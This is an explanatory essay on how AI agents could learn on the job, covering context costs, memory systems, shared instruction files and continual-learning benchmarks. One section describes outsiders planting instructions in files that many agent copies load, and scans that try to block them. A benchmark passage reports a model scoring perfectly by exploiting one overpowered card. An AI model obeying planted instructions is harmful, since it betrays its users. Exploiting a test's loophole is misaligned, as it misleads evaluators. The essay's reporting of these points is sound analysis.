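Epoch AI's figures provide a check on the first assumption. They also include 30,000 tokens a day, but only for what a person reads, equivalent to about three research papers. Epoch AI adds 60,000 for what the person thinks during six hours at 125 words a minute, and rounds the total up to 100,000. A job that requires watching a screen uses far more tokens. At 250 tokens a picture and two pictures a second, a million tokens last about half an hour.

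| What goes into the context | Tokens a day | How long 15 million tokens last |
|---|---|---|
| What a person reads | 30,000 | 500 days |
| What a person reads and thinks | 100,000 | 150 days |
| Everything one of Steinhardt's copies writes in 24 hours | 720,000 | 21 days |
| Screen recording, eight hours | 14.4 million | One day |

The recording is wasteful because most screenshots hardly differ from the one before. At one screenshot every ten seconds, 15 million tokens would last about 21 working days. The estimate therefore holds only for jobs done mostly in writing, and provided the agent saves just selected parts of what it reads and thinks.

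The cost is high but not absurd. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's price as $8 per million input tokens, or $0.20 per million when the text is already cached. At those rates, 15 million tokens would cost $120 to load and $3 for every later call. An agent makes a new call each time it gets a result from a tool, so at 200 calls a day it would cost $600 a day just to reread its history. The real price would probably be higher, because those rates are for much shorter contexts.

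Memory is a tighter limit. At 84 gigabytes per 128,000 tokens, a context of 15 million tokens needs 9.8 terabytes. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 linked chips, has about 14 terabytes of fast memory, so one assistant with a context that long would fill most of a cabinet. Newer designs can store less per token, but a million copies, each with its own history, would still need an enormous amount of hardware. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window and didn't release it because of the cost.

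The third assumption has the least evidence behind it. Amodei said that models lose quality in long contexts because they are given longer texts than they were trained on, which training on longer texts could fix. Patel objected that context windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 and then mostly stayed in that range. The leading models still offer about a million tokens, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in 2025, although the 30-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured would have taken them to about 30 million by now. Developers seem to have found longer windows too expensive, too unreliable or not worth the trouble.

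However, the estimate may be more than a job needs. People forget nearly all the words they read at work last year and still keep their skills. An agent could also throw away most of the text if it could tell which parts to keep.

### Summaries and retrieved memories

The crudest way to choose what to keep is compaction. When the window is nearly full, the model summarises everything so far and continues from the summary. A 5,000-token summary of 900,000 tokens is 1/180 of the original length, and the model has to write it before it is clear which details will be needed later.

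*MemGPT* (2023) adapted a technique from operating systems. A computer with too little fast memory moves data to disk and fetches it when a program needs it. MemGPT does the same with text, so a model with a small context window can work through documents and conversations much longer than the window.

A system of this kind has to decide what to store and what to fetch. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial product that does both with a language model. After each exchange, the model reads the new messages, the ten before them and a running summary, and writes down facts worth keeping, such as that the user is a vegetarian. The program then finds the ten most similar stored facts, and the model adds the new fact, combines it with an old one, deletes an old one that the new fact contradicts, or does nothing. When the user later asks about dinner, the program searches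 for stored facts with a similar meaning and puts them into the context.

The Mem0 team tested its product on ten conversations of about 26,000 tokens each, with about 200 questions per conversation. A second language model graded the answers.

| What the model reads before answering | Tokens | Right answers | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 26,031 | 72.9% | 9.9 seconds |
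| Mem0's facts | 1,764 | 66.9% | 0.7 seconds |
| Mem0's facts, with a map of how they are related | 3,616 | 68.4% | 1.1 seconds |
| The two most similar pieces of the conversation | About 500 | 61.0% | 0.8 seconds |

Mem0 is therefore six points less accurate than using the whole conversation, but it reads one-fifteenth as much text. Although the comparison comes from the company that sells Mem0, it is fairly clear evidence that selective memory reduces accuracy, since the whole conversation still gives the best answers. Accuracy also depends heavily on what the notes leave out. In the same test, ChatGPT's memory feature got only 22% of the questions about time right, mainly because most of its notes had no dates.

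### Playbooks

Facts about a user are only part of what an agent could learn. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe a system called ACE that keeps a playbook of strategies and common mistakes and revises it after each task. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) writes the rule as two equations, where P is the playbook, Δ is a set of edits and φ stands for the weights:

new P = Apply(P, Δ)

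new φ = φ

ACE uses the same model in three roles. The generator attempts the task and marks which playbook entries helped or misled it. The reflector works out what went right or wrong in the attempt. The curator turns these lessons into short entries, each with an identifier and a count of how often it has helped or harmed. Ordinary software then merges the entries into the playbook and removes near-duplicates.

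The curator adds entries instead of rewriting the playbook because a rewrite can erase most of its contents. Zhang and colleagues saw this happen in an earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, which had a model rewrite all its notes after every task. After 60 tasks, the notes had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next rewrite, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes.

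ACE beat the methods it was compared with by an average of 10.6 percentage points on agent tasks and 8.6 on financial ones. The agent tasks came from AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as email. With its weights unchanged, the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% on these tasks without a playbook and 59.4% with one built from practice tasks whose answers were known. The score was still 57.2% when the reflector received no answers, only whether the agent's code had worked.

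The gain depends on feedback, as it does when a developer changes the weights. One of the financial tasks was to label figures in company reports with one of 139 types. When ACE revised its playbook during the test and was shown the correct answer after each attempt, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7%. Without the correct answers, accuracy fell from the same starting point to 67.3%, because the playbook filled up with wrong lessons.

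Rereading a growing playbook is also expensive, though caching reduces the expense. In a test with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of the input came from the cache, which cut input costs by 82.6%. Pruning may be the harder problem. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026), which describes training an agent's experience into its weights instead, reports that ACE's public code only added entries and didn't prune them effectively, so its experiments had to cap the playbook at 100 entries.

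### Instruction files

Programmers write many of the notes themselves. A file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md is stored with a program's code, and a coding agent loads it at the start of each session. *Agent READMEs* (2025) treats these files as the agent's long-term memory, because they save people from explaining the same commands and conventions every time. One example, from a bioinformatics library, has 21 lines. More than 60,000 public GitHub repositories contain such a file, according to *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026).

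Studies have not clearly shown that these files help, despite their popularity. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* tested several coding agents with and without the files and found no significant improvement in how many tasks they solved. The agents followed the files' instructions, and tested and explored more as a result. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared three ways of putting a file into the context, running each task three times with each method on two agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for practitioners, lists both studies' results as null or conflicting.

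A good agent can often work out how to run the tests from the code, so a file that repeats this information adds little. ACE's entries came from an agent's mistakes, which may be why they helped more. The benchmarks also check only whether the code works, so an agent that ignores a firm's conventions can still pass.

### A trained substitute for long text

Eyuboglu and colleagues shrink the cache instead of the text. They freeze the model, start with a small KV cache, and adjust its keys and values with gradient updates until the model responds as if it had the whole text in its window. They call the trained cache a Cartridge. The server trains it once for a given text, such as a patient's medical record, and loads it for every later question.

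Training the Cartridge only to predict the text let the model recite it with 107 times less memory, but the model couldn't answer other kinds of questions about it, much like O'Neill's models that recited a fact without using it. So the researchers had the model read one piece of the text at a time and hold conversations with itself about that piece. They then trained the Cartridge to match, token by token, the probabilities that the model gave with the piece in its context. This is the same principle as self-distillation, except that only the small cache changes.

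On average across the tests, Cartridges matched the full text with 38.6 times less memory and let the server produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. A model with a window of 128,000 tokens could learn from a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, the language that the Hope researchers also used. If the same saving held for 15 million tokens, a text 30 times longer than any tested, 9.8 terabytes of memory would shrink to about 250 gigabytes.

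Making a Cartridge for the 8-billion-weight Llama took about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips, so the method suits texts that many people ask about. The method also causes little forgetting. When the researchers stored the textbook in a LoRA addition of about a gigabyte, the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With a Cartridge of similar size, it fell only to 54.3%.

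A model can also use two Cartridges together without further training. The researchers made one from each of several companies' annual reports, including those of Pepsi and AMD, then loaded them in pairs and asked questions that needed both reports. The model did much better with both Cartridges than with either one alone. Copies could combine what they learned this way without averaging anything, although each added Cartridge takes more memory. But a Cartridge contains keys and values for one particular network, so a developer would have to train it again for each new model release.

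### From one copy to another

Suppose a coding agent spends 40 minutes discovering that a firm's tests hang whenever an old server is still running. At first, this lesson exists only in that copy's KV cache. Before finishing, the agent adds a line to the repository's AGENTS.md: "Stop the local server before running the tests, or they hang." An hour later, a second copy opens the repository for another employee, and the software around the model loads the file into the copy's context. When the second copy is about to run the tests, it attends strongly to that line and stops the server first.

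The second copy has saved 40 minutes by reading about 15 tokens. But the first copy had to recognise the lesson and word it clearly, the software had to save it in the right place and load it at the right time, and the second copy had to act on it. If wording, saving, loading and acting each succeed 90% of the time, a lesson the first copy recognises is used about 66% of the time. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes several that load a subfolder's instructions only when the agent opens a file there. This saves space, but an agent that never opens a file in that subfolder won't see the lessons stored there.

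Shared notes avoid two of the problems with averaging gradients. First, a program can merge a thousand near-identical notes into one. Second, if only one copy encounters a rare fault, its note is as clear as a note from a million copies, whereas its contribution to an average gradient would almost vanish. ACE can merge edits from many tasks in parallel, so it is a form of parallel learning in text.

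But the notes soon outgrow the context window. If each of Steinhardt's million copies wrote one 15-token note a day, together they would produce 15 million tokens. Even if a program discarded 99% of them, the rest would fill a million-token window in a week. After that, the copies have to search the notes, and they will miss any that nobody thinks to look for.

| | Shared notes | Update to shared weights |
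|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds to minutes | About five hours for Cursor's Composer, about ten weeks for most general releases |
| Capacity | About a million tokens at once, and any amount in a searchable store | Lessons from trillions of tokens |
| Cost of using a lesson | Some tokens in every context that loads it | None |
| Readability | Anyone can read and edit a note | Researchers can inspect some effects |
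| Reversibility | Delete the line | Restore the whole previous version |
| Tacit skill | Poor | Good, with enough practice and feedback |

Tacit skill is what people can do but can't fully explain. For example, Cursor's Tab model learned from hundreds of millions of requests when to show a suggestion, a judgment nobody could write down as a page of rules. Epoch AI agrees that a written summary loses much of how somebody did a task, but suggests that much longer contexts or a trained cache like a Cartridge could hold more of it. Examples in the context can also teach some things that no rule would capture, and Lampinen and Chaudhry found that models can generalize more flexibly from context than from fine-tuning.

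### Stale, planted and private notes

Notes can become outdated. If the firm replaces its old server, the line in AGENTS.md may make every later agent look for a process that no longer exists. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends maintaining such files as carefully as any other configuration, and describes inconsistencies in its author's own systems. In one, a code-review tool's description no longer gave the correct number of rules. In another, a single file gave three different counts of the same library. One remedy is to store a fingerprint of the source alongside the note, so that software can detect when the source has changed.

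False notes spread as easily as true ones. If a copy writes that the server failed when the real cause was a slow network, every later copy will repeat the mistake. ACE counts each note's helpful and harmful uses, which offers some protection, and Zhang and colleagues report that the agent stayed above its starting score unless every revision was hostile. That is reassuring when a task shows whether a lesson worked, but a wrong note about a client's preferences, for example, may never cause a visible failure.

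An outsider can also plant a note in a file that thousands of copies read, which is much easier than changing the weights they run on. Agents load instruction files from other people's code, and a model can't reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from a stranger's. *Harness Engineering* describes one agent, Hermes, that scans each file and blocks the whole file if it finds a suspicious pattern. Another, Gemini CLI, loads a project's file only if the user trusts the folder. A scan can miss an attack with new wording, and blocking a whole file also discards its good lessons.

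Confidentiality limits sharing more than any technical problem does. If every customer's assistant saved notes to one shared store, the London firm's price list could turn up word for word in a competitor's context. Developers can prevent such leaks more reliably with notes than with weights, because software can control which copies open which notes. *MemOS* (2025) proposes managing a model's memories like files in an operating system, with permissions and version history. Zhang and colleagues see deleting notes as a practical way to meet privacy laws.

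But permissions also stop useful lessons from spreading. If the server fault came from a widely used program, thousands of other firms would benefit from the same 15-token note, but the first firm's permissions would stop them from reading it. Before the note could be shared more widely, somebody would have to check that it contained no secrets and was true at other firms. The developer would face the same questions of consent and testing as when it trains on customers' work, though it could answer them for one readable line at a time.

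### Whether better memory would be enough

The case for relying on memory divides the work between notes and releases. Notes store what is particular to a job, such as a firm's customers and its odd software, and each new release makes the model more capable in general. The agent keeps short reminders in its context at all times and puts the details in documents that it can open when needed. Suppose half of a million-token window is free for reminders, and the agent does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens about each:

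500,000 ÷ 10,000 = 50 days

A new model would then take over the notes and condense them. Recent Fable releases have been further apart than that, so the space would run out before the next model arrived. At 5,000 tokens a day it would last 100 days. Most reminders could be much shorter, since they only have to point to a document.

Developers can also train models to take better notes. After a model finishes a task and writes its notes, a fresh copy could use them to attempt several other tasks. The reward could depend on how well both copies did, minus a penalty for the length of the notes. Some of the later tasks should be unrelated to the first, so that the model also learns when to ignore a note. This method only has to run a model to score each set of notes, whereas SEAL had to fine-tune one.

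Coding is the best evidence for this view. Amodei told Patel that customers rarely complained about Claude being unfamiliar with their code, because it could read in one session what a new employee would take six months to learn. Patel replied that a codebase is a written memory of the work and that few other jobs have one. Both points seem right. Where people already write down what they do, a model can get much of what an employee learns on the job by reading it in the context window. In other jobs, someone has to create the record first, and agents can record only the work they see.

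The case against relying on notes is that they can't contain everything an agent needs to learn. An agent that has read a thousand pages of advice still works with the same network, and if that network can't do some step of a task, a description of the step may not help. The Kalamang example shows that this limit is less restrictive than it sounds, since a model that barely knew the language could translate from it after reading a textbook. But a skill like Tab's consists of countless small judgments that are hard to put in a textbook, and training can adjust billions of weights for them at once.

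Notes also become harder to use as they accumulate. Before each decision, an agent has to find the relevant notes, use compute to read them, and combine them, whereas an experienced employee doesn't have to look up years of notes. If 20 notes are relevant and the agent has an independent 95% chance of finding each, it finds all of them only 36% of the time. Updating the weights avoids this search but brings back the risks of forgetting and delay.

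A developer can use both. Notes work at once, and agents can use them while finding out which lessons are true. The developer could then use self-distillation to train the next version to work as if it had the notes in its context. Lessons the new version has learned can be removed from the file to make room for others. Training on the London firm's private notes would require private weights too, so those lessons may be better left in the file.

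## Do AI agents improve with experience?

A stored lesson, whether in a file or in the weights, is useful only if it improves the agent's later work. Ordinary benchmarks can't show whether it does, because they give a model unrelated problems, start it afresh on each one, and report the share it solves. A strong model can score 90% on such a test without learning anything during it.

Running the same problems in sequence, with the agent's memory left on, doesn't fix this. In an August 2026 talk, Parth Asawa, who leads the Continual Learning Bench project, gave the example of a mathematics competition, where solving the first problem probably won't help with the second because the two have nothing in common. A test of learning needs problems that share something the agent can discover from feedback, and the agent has to do badly enough at first to have room to improve.

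### Gain

Asawa and colleagues run each system through the same problems in two ways. In one, the system keeps whatever it has stored, which could be the conversation, its notes or changed weights. In the other, the program resets the system after every problem. Gain is the difference in reward:

gain = reward with experience − reward without it

A hard problem lowers both rewards, and a capable model raises both, so the difference mostly reflects what the system learned. Tasks use different scales, so the researchers divide the gain by the room for improvement:

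normalized gain = (reward with experience − reward without it) / (maximum reward − reward without it)

If a system averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, it has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, so its normalized gain is 25%. A stronger model that scores 0.80 with or without experience has a normalized gain of zero, although most customers would prefer it. Education researchers have used the same ratio to compare physics classes that start the year at different levels.

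### Six tasks with something to discover

Continual Learning Bench has 301 problems in six domains. Two or three specialists in each domain checked that the work was realistic and that lessons from early problems would help with later ones.

| Task | Problems | What the agent could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a product database | 40 | How the tables are organised and which units they use |
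| Fixing bugs in two open-source programs | 19 | Where the important code is and how to run the tests |
| Mapping radio transmitters | 90 | Which channels exist, including those silent at the moment |
| Estimating survival with a fictional disease | 20 | Risk factors that five differently biased studies have in common |
| Playing poker | 120 | The fixed habits of each opponent |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | How fast each group of products grows in three cities |

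In the database task, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers a question. A right answer scores 1 minus the share of the 15 queries used, so a right answer after three queries scores 0.8. A wrong answer scores 0. The researchers took real data on Amazon products and reviews and gave the columns cryptic names. To count the verified purchases of electronics, for example, an agent has to know that electronics are "g2" and that the column for verified purchases is "vrf". An agent that remembers this from an earlier question needs one query instead of three or four.

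After question 20, the researchers change the database. They add a column of updated electronics prices but leave the old column in place, so old queries still run but return outdated prices. They also split some review dates into separate year and month columns, and delete 30% of the original dates. According to the paper, the agent must detect the change itself, but Asawa said in his talk that the model is told about it. Either way, the agent gets feedback when its answers are wrong. A common failure was holding on to an early false belief about the database despite this feedback.

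### Plain context against memory systems

The researchers tested 12 systems, each combining a model with a way of remembering. The simplest way is to keep the whole conversation in the context window. Another is a notepad, which the agent rewrites as it works. Mem0 retrieves stored facts, ACE maintains a playbook, and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex summarise their conversations when they get long. Each system did every task five times, except Codex, which the researchers mostly ran once to save money. The table shows eight of the 12 results from the June 2026 paper, with 95% confidence intervals.

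| Memory | Model | Normalized gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| Plain context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% ± 3.8 | $7.60 |
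| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats systems built for memory. Their results support this well for ACE, which cost the most and gained little, but not for Mem0, which gained as much as plain context at the same price when both used the same model. The confidence intervals are also too narrow, because they leave out random variation in the run without experience, which the researchers did only once for each system.

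The project's public leaderboard gives different figures. Plain context and Claude Code tie there for the highest gain at 24.1%, ACE gets 7.7%, and the notepad with GPT-5.4 gets 15.6%, twice its score in the paper. The order in the middle of the table is therefore unreliable.

Results vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The next table gives Sonnet 4.6's average reward per problem on each task with plain context, calculated from the paper's totals.

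| Task | Without experience | With experience | Maximum | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture sales | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1 | 71% |
| Database | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1 | 25% |
| Radio transmitters | 0.22 | 0.41 | 1 | 24% |
| Bug fixing | 0.37 | 0.51 | 1 | 23% |
| Disease survival | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.162 | 7% |
| Poker | 2.64 | 2.83 | 9.49 | 3% |

Furniture sales account for almost half of the overall gain, and the average gain on the other five tasks is only 16%. In the sales task, the agent gets only one store's figures for the past year. An agent that keeps its files soon has several years of data from all three stores, so it can make much better forecasts with ordinary statistics. Similarly, much of the radio task is remembering a transmitter that has gone quiet. These abilities are useful, but they are closer to good record-keeping than to acquiring a skill.

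The system gained least on tasks where it had to work out something that no single record contained. The poker opponents follow fixed rules, and one calls every bet, so a player who notices this can make a lot of money. Sonnet barely did better with 120 hands of experience than with none. The survival task is harder to interpret, because the agent gets no score between problems and can only check the studies against each other.

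Agents sometimes did worse with experience. Sonnet won 317 big blinds (the unit of stake) over the 120 poker hands when it had no memory, but only 115 when it had its own notes on the earlier hands. With experience, five of the 12 systems did worse at poker and seven did worse at estimating survival, although some of these differences are small enough to be chance.

The survival task also shows why gain can't be the only measure. Sonnet with a notepad had the largest gain of any system on that task and the lowest reward. It would have made better estimates by assuming that every group of patients had the study's average survival rate. Its gain was large only because its estimates without the notepad's history were even worse.

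### Keeping old lessons and learning new ones

Asawa and colleagues separate stability from plasticity by looking at the points where a task changes, such as the database migration or a new poker opponent. On the first problem after a change, the agent has only its older experience to use, so they count any gain there as stability. They count gains on the problems after that as plasticity.

Sonnet with a notepad was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. Plain context and Claude Code adapted fastest. ACE and GPT-5.4 with plain context showed almost no stability, which suggests they learned each version of a task while working on it and lost much of the benefit when the task changed.

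In one sales run, the agent decided its sales forecast for a king-size bed frame in New York was too high, and cut it to about 228 a year with no growth. After the next score, it decided the new forecast was too low, and predicted that sales would grow 16% a year, from 321 to 580. A person who had guessed too high and then too low would probably try something in between, but the agent reacted to the latest score each time and gave too little weight to what it already knew about the store.

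In a survival run, the agent had a relevant lesson available but didn't see that it applied. By the fifteenth problem, it had seen studies with data on family history and memory tests. The current study lacked those columns, so the agent decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups belonged to another study and gave all 28 the same three survival figures. It earned 0.005, almost nothing.

Asawa suggested that notes can make this kind of error harder to correct, because a model may treat what it wrote down as settled. He offered this as an intuition and said he would have to study specific failures to answer fully. The notepad's poker result fits his suggestion, but the paper doesn't trace that loss to a particular false note.

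The tasks in Continual Learning Bench are short compared with a job, ranging from 12 to 120 problems. This helps plain context, because most of what happened still fits in the window. Asawa wants to add sequences of hundreds or thousands of problems, and doesn't know whether plain context would still do best. The researchers tested no method that changes the weights, so we don't know from their results whether self-distillation, for example, would do better than notes. They are still measuring how well people do on some of the tasks, so there is no human score to compare with 25.4%.

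The models are also old. In late November 2026, the leaderboard still had only the original 12 systems, with no models from the Fable or GPT-6 families. SkillLearnBench, another 2026 benchmark, tests whether agents reuse skills on related tasks. According to Asawa and colleagues, it organises its tasks around a list of skills fixed in advance, so an agent has less to discover for itself.

### Practising a board game

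Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports results for newer models on a test in which agents play the same obscure board game over and over. The player explores a wilderness, mostly by playing cards, and can complete up to 21 objectives. An experienced person needs two to four hours for one playthrough of the part that Epoch AI uses. The agents get the rulebook and can keep notes. Only their last playthroughs count, so they can experiment in the earlier ones.

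In the first results, published in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs, far below an expert player's score of 20 objectives.

The agents kept ignoring enemies and obstacles, which is a tactical mistake in this game because they then cause fatigue. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round this way and gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds a day, not much better than the five from random play.

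The agents also experimented very little. Players can choose among 32 broad types of deck, and may complete twice as many objectives with the best type as with the worst, yet each model used its favourite type in at least half of its practice games. When the researchers supplied a strategy guide by an experienced player, the agents completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later, more detailed guide helped more. So these models could make some use of good notes even though they were unable to write such notes themselves.

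Later in July, Epoch AI added a measure much like gain. This learning score is an agent's better score from its last two playthroughs, after eight for practice, minus the same model's score when it gets only two playthroughs and no practice. At first the learning score was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice than without in one version of the experiment, and other leading models completed two or three more.

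Agents had seemed to lack this ability, but that changed quickly. Still, the benefit of practice seems to level off early. Agents with 18 playthroughs did little better than those with ten, whereas a person can need dozens to master the game.

The software that manages an agent's context affected scores about as much as practice did. Epoch AI compared summarising the conversation at 250,000 tokens with waiting until the context window was about 90% full. Summarising early lowered Claude Fable 5's score by about 2.5 objectives and raised GPT-5.5's by about 2.8. Generality Labs, an outside auditor, found that the agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them, and recommended forcing the agents to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure.

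Epoch AI also paid people to play the game under similar conditions for up to 60 hours each. It used the results of 13 of them, the best of whom completed all 21 objectives. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, Epoch AI has reported that frontier models score higher on average than the median person and occasionally match the best person's score.

A high score doesn't show how an agent achieved it, though. According to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card, and earlier models had played it without recognizing how strong it was. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it lets a player avoid most of the tactics the test is meant to measure. Astra might have discovered the trick through practice or worked it out from the card's text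 before playing a game. Distinguishing the two requires comparing performance with and without practice.

People can't forget their practice, so Epoch AI measures their improvement by comparing their last two playthroughs with their first two. This may exaggerate how much they learned, since they knew the early games wouldn't count, but the researchers found no sign in the records that anyone had treated those games as throwaways.

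### Learning one game and learning across many

AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to a perfect score in eight months. The benchmark puts an agent into an unfamiliar turn-based game with no instructions. The agent has to find out what its actions do, what the rules are and what counts as winning, and it scores higher if it uses fewer actions. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

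| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March 2026 | 0.50% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ in what the model can remember during a game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises the conversation when it gets long. With the same weights and reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 98.6% in the adapted one. It still scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with its reasoning turned off, so memory affected this model's score far more than the amount of reasoning did.

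Astra's notes were unusually compact. It invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position and state. In a separate test where it could also run code, it built a small library of programs for a maze game. It began with one that found paths, then added others for fighting guards and predicting where patrols would move.

Astra also learned from less experience than people needed. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions among those who completed each level. In the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games.

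These results are strong evidence that a frontier model can learn something new during use, with no change to its weights. They are much weaker evidence that it can accumulate lessons, because the notes and preserved reasoning last for only one game and the benchmark doesn't measure whether playing the first game helps with the tenth. Scores rose from 0.50% to 70.3% as OpenAI trained and released new models, not because any copy of a model improved with practice.

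If the London firm installed an unfamiliar filing program, an agent that does well on ARC-AGI-3 could probably work out how to use it in a morning, perhaps faster than the clerk. Whether the agent would work better in its second year than in its first week depends on what it kept from hundreds of earlier tasks and whether it noticed when the firm changed its procedures. The database task in Continual Learning Bench comes closer to testing this, but the project hasn't published a score for Astra. The ARC-AGI-3 games also have fixed rules and a definite way to win, while the clerk's colleagues may disagree about what a good letter looks like.

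ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* tests learning within a single task over longer periods. Agents can work on each of its 134 realistic tasks for at least 12 hours. Averaged over the tasks, performance follows an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale, so each further improvement near the end takes much more interaction than the one before. ByteDance Seed estimates that learning speed has doubled about every three months across model generations. But an agent can raise its score by trying many solutions and keeping the best one. To find out whether it learned anything more general, the researchers would have to give it a related task and compare it with an agent that hadn't done the first.

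## The argument that missing on-the-job learning is a major bottleneck

On a benchmark, an agent can do well by trying many solutions and keeping the best one. Patel argues that most jobs demand more than this. New employees usually do a job badly for some months and then get much better at it, and he thinks employers pay mostly for that improvement. He made the case in June 2025 in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, an essay on the website of his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which he later defined as the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely. The argument runs as follows:

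1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. Models don't do this, so a customer is stuck with the abilities that the developer trained in.
3. Prompts, notes and custom training can't make up for it.
4. Until someone solves this, models won't do most jobs, even if they do many single tasks well.

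### Five out of ten

Patel had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools to help produce his podcast. He had models clean up automatic transcripts, pick out clips to post, and write essays with him passage by passage. These are short, self-contained tasks with text as input and output, which ought to suit a language model perfectly, but he rated the results five out of ten. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked, whereas he had no way to give a model general feedback that lasted.

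The models did learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its first few paragraphs were bad and he rewrote them himself. It then knew enough about his style from the rewrites to make good suggestions, but it lost this when the session ended. Summaries were a poor substitute. Claude Code would often undo an optimization that had taken a lot of work, because the summary left out why the optimization had been made.

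He compares writing notes for a model to an absurd way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries the instrument, and the teacher sends her away at her first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never held a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody will play well on a first attempt, however good the notes become.

Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, had said on the podcast that companies could automate white-collar work within five years even if AI progress stopped, because data on these tasks is easy to collect. Patel thought less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. He expected that models would do many of the subtasks fairly well, but that firms would still hire people for the jobs, as he did for his transcripts.

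### Even odds on 2028 and 2032

Patel would take an even bet on 2028 for an AI that can do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing receipts and emailing people for missing invoices. He would take the same bet on 2032 for an AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. For example, after six months, an AI video editor would understand his channel and audience as well as a human editor would.

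The tax forecast depends more on computer use than on learning. Patel expected slow progress because an agent may work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and because there is no collection of recorded computer use comparable to the text on the web. Douglas and Bricken expected agents to manage taxes by the end of 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Patel's essay at length in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, on Don't Worry About the Vase. He objected that tax work breaks down into small steps that can be checked one at a time. He also thought the human standard was lower than it sounds, since his own accountants, at a prestigious firm, had once left out his city tax. He was inclined to bet on earlier dates for both forecasts.

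Patel's forecast allows for AGI arriving long after 2030. The computation used for leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold in five years, and he doubted that there would be enough chips, power or money to sustain this after 2030. If AGI hasn't arrived by about then, he expects the chance of it in any given year to fall sharply.

His argument also led him to a conclusion close to Steinhardt's projection. If a model could learn on the job, its copies would spread through the economy, do different jobs and merge their lessons, so that one model would in effect be learning every job at once. Patel thought such a model might quickly become a functional superintelligence without further algorithmic progress. Steinhardt added up the copies' experience and assumed that they would learn from it, which Patel considers the hard part.

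Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found the corollary reasonable in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, but thought it might take longer if efficient learning needs a lot of computation. He put the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would then match

10²⁷ ÷ (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300 lifetimes

If a model could learn as efficiently as the best people with the same amount of computation, developers would already have enough chips to make it vastly superhuman. Greenblatt concluded that models will either learn less from each experience than people do or use more computation to learn from it.

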